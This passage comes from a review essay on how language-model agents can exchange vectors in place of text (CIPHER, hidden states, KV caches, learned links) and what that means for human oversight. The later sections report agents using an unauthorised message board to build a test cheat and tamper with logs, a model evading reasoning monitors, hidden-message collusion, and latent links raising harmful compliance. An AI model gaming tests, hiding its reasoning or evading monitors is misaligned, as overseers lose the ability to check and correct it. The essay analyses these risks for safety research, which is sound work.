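To find out why, they compared the model's next prediction after an averaged embedding with its prediction after a single token. The averaged embedding led to nearly the same prediction as the most likely token alone, and often a completely different one from the second most likely token. They then averaged pairs of tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, as in the toy example of "9" and "6", at points where the two tokens led to different continuations. Using the "logit lens", which converts a model's inner layers into token predictions,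 they found traces of both continuations in the first two or three layers. In later layers, the first token's continuation dominated and the second's faded.

The model then bases its next average on the most likely token and repeats this at each step, so soft thinking behaves much like greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues call this the "Greedy Pitfall".

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach reached the same conclusion in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026). At every fiftieth step of soft thinking, they replaced the averaged embedding with the embedding of the most likely token and compared the model's internal states with and without the swap. In QwQ-32B, which Wu and colleagues had also used, the average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

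That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the averages were hardly mixed. Their mean entropy was 0.18, about what a split of 96% to 4% between two tokens would give. Replacing such an average with its main token changes very little, whatever the model does with real mixtures. The 0.6 and 0.4 test by Wu and colleagues is better evidence because it used averages with a substantial second token. A useful finding from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues is that the competing tokens at uncertain positions were typically prepositions or punctuation marks, not different answers.

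If a CIPHER debater reads its partner's vectors the same way, the 0.4 weight on "6" that the method preserves is mostly lost inside the receiver. CIPHER would still work, because the most likely tokens form an ordinary argument, but it would have little advantage over text, which matches the reruns. This may not fully explain the original results, because the settings differed. Wu and colleagues ran soft thinking at a temperature of 0.6 and dropped unlikely tokens from the average, while CIPHER's best Arithmetic pair included a debater at 1.75, whose averages are far more mixed. The older LLaMA models may also handle averages differently.

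Averaged embeddings did become useful when Wu and colleagues added randomness. Their best version adds a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability before computing the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(g_i + \log p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(g_j + \log p_j)/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The noise lets a different token have the largest weight each time, as in sampling, while the vector stays a mixture. This version outscored sampled text by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 points on average. CIPHER has no such noise, and using two debaters at different temperatures is a crude substitute for it.

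Training may help more. *SofT-GRPO* combines Gumbel noise with reinforcement learning and reports better results than the same kind of training on ordinary tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs that small models represented several options at once when trained from scratch to reason in vectors, but not when only fine-tuned from existing ones. CIPHER uses existing models without any training, the approach with the least support.

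### Richer messages

By 2025, most work on letting models communicate without text had moved away from averaged embeddings. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which compares eighteen methods, describes CIPHER's gains as modest and its messages as the least informative of the three kinds it covers. The other two kinds are hidden states, the vectors a model computes for a token at its inner layers, and KV caches, the keys and values it stores for earlier tokens so that later ones can attend to them.

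Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, argued that the final layers discard information that doesn't help predict the next token but might help another model. In their method, the sender processes its prompt up to layer 26, and its hidden state for the last token replaces the receiver's at the same layer. The receiver then continues from that layer and writes an answer. With LLaMA-3.2-3B sending to LLaMA-3.1-8B, this method scored 47% on Formal Logic, compared with 37% for written debate, and used less than a quarter of the computation. On GSM8K it scored lower than written debate, 64% to 75%. Each test had only 100 questions.

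Ramesh and Li left CIPHER out of their comparison, writing that it needs a shared tokenizer and a shared embedding table. The tokenizer requirement is an obstacle for some of their pairs, such as Qwen and LLaMA. But CIPHER doesn't need a shared embedding table, as its debates between LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B had shown. Ramesh and Li could have tested CIPHER on their main pair of LLaMA models, which have a common vocabulary.

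Ramesh and Li's own method then did far worse than CIPHER in a test by Shi and colleagues. Ramesh and Li had tested it on a game in which the sender knows which landmark a person is visiting and the receiver must name the country. Two copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B got 83% right. Shi and colleagues used the same model on a similar game, and the method scored 0.00, against 0.57 for CIPHER. They attribute the failure to the overwriting of the receiver's hidden state, but Ramesh and Li had overwritten it too, so the difference must lie in details of the set-up.

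Tang and colleagues, who reran CIPHER, kept the text and added to it. For each token the sender writes, the program records how much the hidden state changed from the previous token:

$$s_i = h_i - h_{i-1}$$

When the receiver reads that token, the program adds $s_i$ to the receiver's hidden state at the same layer. Using the change instead of the state is meant to leave out the sender's prompt and role. These "state deltas" beat debate in words in all twelve comparisons in the table above, by 3.6 points on average. Adding the raw hidden states worked less well, and on Formal Logic with Qwen2.5-7B it was worse than text alone.

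Shi and colleagues proposed KVComm, in which the receiver gets the sender's keys and values from selected layers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69 with KVComm using 70% of the layers, 0.57 with CIPHER and 0.52 with text. A single model that read both the document and the question scored 0.74. Much of KVComm's advantage comes from the task, though, because the receiver can look up what it needs in the sender's representation of the whole document, while CIPHER and text depend on a summary by a model that hasn't seen the question.

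Three more methods build on hidden states or KV caches. Interlat trains an adapter that lets the receiver read compressed hidden states. ThoughtComm infers "latent thoughts" from several agents and combines them in a shared workspace. In LatentMAS, each agent reasons by feeding its last-layer states back into itself, then passes on its KV cache. The Interlat and LatentMAS papers report better results than text or a single model, often with less computation.

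### Messages from the wrong question

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a receiver used what the sender worked out, because a message also gives the receiver more input to process and may change how long or in what style it reasons. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026), Zhang and Emu tested for this by replacing the message with one of roughly the same length that the same sender had produced for a different question in the same benchmark. They kept everything else the same.

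The total gain from a message then splits into two parts. If $U$ is the accuracy with the right message, with a wrong one or with none,

$$U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{wrong}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{wrong}})$$

The first part on the right remains even when the message is about another question, and only the second depends on the message's content. Zhang and Emu averaged the results over four wrong messages per question. They tested LatentMAS with two Qwen3 models on GSM8K, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the competition problems of MATH-500. The table gives all effects in percentage points.

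| Model and test | Questions | Total gain | Kept with a wrong message | Due to the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | -1.0 | -6.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | 1.7 | 4.0 | -2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | -0.6 | -3.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.0 | -1.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

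On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B gained 15.0 points, and more than half of that gain remained when the message was about another problem. Qwen3-8B kept about four fifths of its gain with an unrelated message. On GSM8K, by contrast, an unrelated message hurt Qwen3-4B's performance, but the right content helped by 5.2 points, which offset most of the harm and left a total effect close to zero.

Zhang and Emu also let the receiver produce a message for itself with the same amount of computation. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the partner's message beat both the self-made message and no message by 10.0 points. Even a partner's message produced from the wrong problem gained 8 points, though it is hard to think of a useful fact it could have conveyed. It may have shortened the receiver's reasoning. The program cut responses off at 2,048 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, so shorter reasoning could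 raise the score.

The samples are very small, and each MATH-500 result comes from a single run. The 6.7 points for the right content amount to four questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 12.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, the interval for the right content includes zero.

The audit covers LatentMAS, not CIPHER. Zhang and Emu describe how to swap CIPHER's averaged embeddings in the same way but report no results for that swap. The nearest equivalent is still the debate Pham and colleagues ran with a partner answering the wrong questions, but they didn't use it to split CIPHER's gain into these two parts.

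### Debate against a plain vote

CIPHER's comparison with debate in words matters less if debate in words is itself a weak baseline. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared written debate among five copies of a model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. It tested three forms of debate, each with two, three and five rounds, on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best of the nine debate setups averaged 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The result is quite strong, because picking the best setup afterwards favours debate and the vote needed much less computation. Debate did beat the vote on some benchmarks, including Formal Logic with both models.

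Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and chooses answers in proportion to the weights. After each round, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it. Suppose the weights add up to $S$, there are $N$ agents and each gives the correct answer with probability $p$. The weight of the correct answer is then $Sp$, and on average it grows by $Np$, so the expected new probability is

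$$\frac{Sp + Np}{S + N} = p$$

Debate can make a group more certain, but on average it doesn't make the agents more accurate. A vote can still improve on a single answer.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that agents only count each other's answers. A model that can recognise a correct calculation will move towards it more often than away from it. The argument also assumes that the agents are equal, which isn't true of pairs such as LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, where debate mostly helped the weaker model.

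Ramesh and Li argue that CIPHER could help here because its messages convey how confident the sender is. An uncertain debater could then give way to a confident one, which would help if confident answers are more often right. The soft-thinking studies make it doubtful that an untrained receiver picks up much of that information. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues included a vote in their tests. Voting requires only the models' answers, and in the experiments of Choi and colleagues it beat the best written debate by 3.1 and 2.5 points, not far below the 3.6 points that state deltas gained over words.

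## Whether people can read what the agents exchange (2023 to 2026)

A person can turn a CIPHER message back into text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, but the text leaves out the extra information that the method is meant to send. Pham and colleagues called the messages "human interpretable" because they can be converted this way. They also argued that people don't necessarily need to understand what models tell each other in the middle of a debate. How much the missing information matters depends on whether vectors replace text between agents that people have to supervise. No deployed system is publicly known to have made that change.

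### Reading a CIPHER message

The readout returns one token per position, as sampling does. In the earlier toy example, it returned "9" and dropped the 0.4 weight on "6". Pham and colleagues attribute CIPHER's gains to less likely tokens like this "6", so anyone who reads only the readout misses the information that is supposed to make the messages better than words.

The sender has to compute every token's probability to average the token embeddings, so whoever runs it can save the probabilities and print the most likely tokens at each position, such as "9 (60%), 6 (40%)". If nobody saved them, an auditor with the sender's weights, prompt, temperature and vectors can recompute the probabilities by running the vectors through the model again.

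An auditor who has only the vectors is worse off, because many different sets of token weights can produce the same vector. LLaMA2-70B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but each embedding has only 8,192 numbers, so an averaged embedding gives 8,192 equations for 32,000 unknown weights. For example, if four tokens' embeddings were at the corners of a square, the centre could be an equal mix of either pair of opposite corners.

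The vector may reveal more than this count suggests. At low temperatures, a few tokens usually have nearly all the weight, and a different mixture of so few tokens would rarely give the same vector. The model also can't produce every possible set of weights, because it computes all 32,000 scores from a hidden state of 8,192 numbers. An auditor who has the model but not the prompt could search for a hidden state that leads to the observed vector, though the search might find more than one.

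High temperatures make the messages much harder to read. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest of LLaMA2-70B's vocabulary. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.75, the highest in the CIPHER paper's lists, cuts that token's weight to about 4%. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, so the drop would usually be smaller. As the weight spreads out, the average embedding moves towards the middle of the embedding table, and the nearest token may just be one near the middle. This could explain some of the backticks in the paper's arithmetic example. A list of the ten most likely tokens wouldn't help much either if most of the weight lay outside it.

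The claim that people can interpret the messages is therefore much stronger for the lower-temperature debater, which gives CIPHER's final answer, than for the higher-temperature one.

At moderate temperatures, the readout can be fluent without explaining the debate. In another of the paper's examples, two copies of LLaMA2-70B at temperatures of 0.40 and 1.00 worked out how much water a tank still needed. Both opening messages read as ordinary English, but both mistakenly took three quarters of the tank's capacity instead of three quarters of what one person had pumped. The final answer got this step right. The text doesn't show whether the model reworked the problem, as debaters using words also do, or picked up something from the vectors that the readout left out.

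Even a full list of probabilities shows only what went into a message, not what the receiver takes from it. The soft-thinking studies found that untrained models mostly follow the most likely token. If CIPHER's debaters do the same, the readout is a fairly good guide to the debate, but the method has little advantage over words. The method has a real advantage if the debaters also use the rest of the average, but the readout misses that part.

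An experiment could test this by adapting Zhang and Emu's audit, which swapped in messages from other questions. It would instead replace each vector with the embedding of the token in its readout. If the receiver's answers stayed the same, a person reading the text would have seen the information the receiver relied on.

### From text to learned links

Other kinds of latent communication are harder to read than CIPHER. The order in this table is a judgement, not a measurement, of how much a person can recover with existing tools.

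| Channel | What a person can read |
|---|---|
| Text | The whole message, in the form the receiver gets it |
| Averaged embeddings | The nearest token at each position, and the likeliest tokens if the sender's probabilities are available |
| Hidden states | Rough guesses from tools such as the logit lens |
| KV caches | Very little directly, but sometimes the text that the cache came from |
| Learned links | Very little, since the vectors need not resemble any token |

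According to *Beyond tokens*, one token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state takes up more than 40,000. Most of those bits may be useless to the receiver, but a reviewer can't tell in advance which ones matter.

How much of a KV cache's content people can read depends on where it came from. If the cache was computed from a document, as in KVComm's tests, a reviewer can read the document. In LatentMAS, the cache also covers steps that the agent reasoned through in vectors, which have no corresponding text.

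A learned link is a small network that converts the sender's hidden states into input vectors for the receiver. It is trained to help the receiver answer correctly, which doesn't require the vectors to stay close to real tokens. Replacing each vector with its nearest token would still produce words, but they could be misleading.

Such links can also change how safely a system behaves. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared text with learned links in three arrangements of small models. They trained the links only on harmless tasks and left the models unchanged, yet the systems complied with harmful requests more often than with text. This may be because the training rewarded completing tasks but not refusing when appropriate. The risk therefore extends beyond agents hiding plans from people, and testing each model separately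 would have missed it. The researchers also tampered with links to make the systems comply more often, and retraining those links alone substantially reduced the harm.

### Keeping text beside the vectors

Some designs send text and vectors together. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, trained agents to put their reasoning into six vectors per turn and then write a short answer in words. An agent first learns to produce these mixed messages on its own, with a loss that pulls its internal state just before the answer towards the state it would have had after reasoning in words. Agents then practise on each other's messages.

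The written part improves the agents' accuracy too. When Mou and colleagues removed it from all but the final round, average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 50.3%. The written part also lets HyLaT agents work with text-only agents.

For oversight, however, HyLaT keeps the less useful half readable. A reviewer can see that an agent chose option A, but the explanation is in the vectors, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this channel "remains opaque". The state deltas described earlier are better for oversight because the sender still writes its full message and sends the vectors in addition. But the vectors raised accuracy, so the receiver must be getting something from them that a reader of the text doesn't get.

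The two parts of any mixed message, the sentence and the vectors, may also disagree. *Beyond tokens* recommends binding them together both cryptographically and in meaning. Cryptography can show that nobody altered the message on the way, but not that the two parts mean the same thing, and a sender with valid credentials can still send something harmful.

### Whether oversight depends on readable messages

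The main safety worry about latent communication is that developers will adopt it if vectors work better or use less compute than text, which would weaken oversight because people oversee agents by reading what they write. *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a forum post, makes this argument about LatentMAS. It also warns that a harmful plan could pass from agent to agent without appearing in words.

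The investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how useful text can be to investigators. The research group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined how OpenAI agents behaved during the July 2026 incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for the test they were taking, and then they worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* that METR drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, fears that what a future investigator finds will "just be numbers everywhere".

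But readable text didn't prevent the break-in. It helped investigators afterwards, although the agents had tried to tamper with logs. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), many people think OpenAI could have stepped in much sooner if it had monitored the agents' reasoning better. The amount of text is also a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even when every log is readable, the reasoning behind a decision may be scattered across many agents, so no single log contains all of it.

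Text can also mislead. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a "unique opportunity" for safety, but "not a panacea". An automated monitor can flag suspicious reasoning so that a developer can block or review the resulting action, but the text doesn't include everything that led to that action. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can learn to encode their reasoning when training rewards it, and that agents in simulations colluded through hidden messages without being explicitly trained to.

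OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a recent example of weaker monitoring. Astra controlled its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade monitors, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to try. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

Agents may also drift into a private shorthand without trying to hide anything. Eadicicco quotes researchers who expect this if training rewards speed or brevity. Bold Data's *GPT-6 Astra* shows a message from one Astra thread to another in which many words run together. A single user's example is weak evidence of how common this is, but it comes from a product people use.

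These objections show that readable messages aren't sufficient for oversight, but not that vectors would be just as good. When agents use text, a monitor sees exactly what the receiver gets, even if the message is dishonest or in code. When they use vectors, the monitor sees a translation and may not know what the translation leaves out. Better tools for reading vectors could narrow this gap, but the tools themselves can fail.

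### Whether vectors are better or cheaper

Developers have little reason to replace text with CIPHER. Its gain was small and mostly disappeared in later tests, and the sender still has to compute a new vector for every position. Mou and colleagues tested it on eight datasets in debates between three copies of Llama-3.2-1B. Compared with debate in words, CIPHER's average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher when averaged over the agents and 0.3 points lower when the agents voted. It used 9% fewer tokens and took 12% less time.

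Other methods save many more tokens. HyLaT used 72 tokens per question, while a text-only version trained on the same data used 505 and was 0.6 points more accurate. In the study by Huzaifa and colleagues, learned links used 30 to 53% fewer tokens than text and scored higher in five of six comparisons on harmless tasks. The text agents in that study had no comparable training, though, and in the HyLaT experiments training alone cut written debate from 1,248 tokens per question to 505.

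Mou and colleagues adapted LatentMAS, the latent method behind the forum post's warning, to multi-turn debates. It scored below a single agent on all eight datasets, although they caution that the adaptation may have disadvantaged it.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always save time, because the system also has to move the vectors. According to *Beyond tokens*, sending vectors is faster only if the transfer takes less time than writing and rereading the text would. The transfer time includes setup, converting the vectors for the receiver, inserting them, and moving the data, which takes the size of the message divided by the speed of the connection. Two agents on the same chip can meet this condition fairly easily, but a large KV cache sent over a slow network may not.

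The strongest results so far also come from small models. Mou and colleagues used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the largest model in the study by Huzaifa and colleagues had 8 billion. These experiments don't show that vectors will save money in large systems, though it is plausible.

### Whether developers would adopt them

According to the forum post, adoption is almost certain if the gains are real. But agents from different companies usually can't exchange vectors, and developers who debug a system want to read its messages. HyLaT also doesn't yet work with vLLM, a common program for running models. These practical obstacles would matter least to a large AI company that runs many copies of its own model, and the savings could also be greatest there.

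Reports about Astra in September 2026 showed that a leading company may accept some loss of readable reasoning in exchange for efficiency, though they concerned reasoning inside one model, not messages between agents. According to the reports, OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) noted that the technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses were complaining about costs.

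OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of the 2023 model GPT-4. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, added that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model larger could have the same effect. The drop in monitorability that OpenAI measured therefore can't simply be attributed to recurrence.

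There is much less evidence of adoption for communication between agents. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their method, Interlat, as a "feasibility study" in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. Some systems reuse KV caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but *Beyond tokens* distinguishes this from sending a message in vectors. The lack of known deployments is weak evidence that there are none, because companies could use latent communication internally without announcing it. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies publish how they trade off performance against monitorability, ideally with criteria for identifying designs that could make communication between agents opaque.
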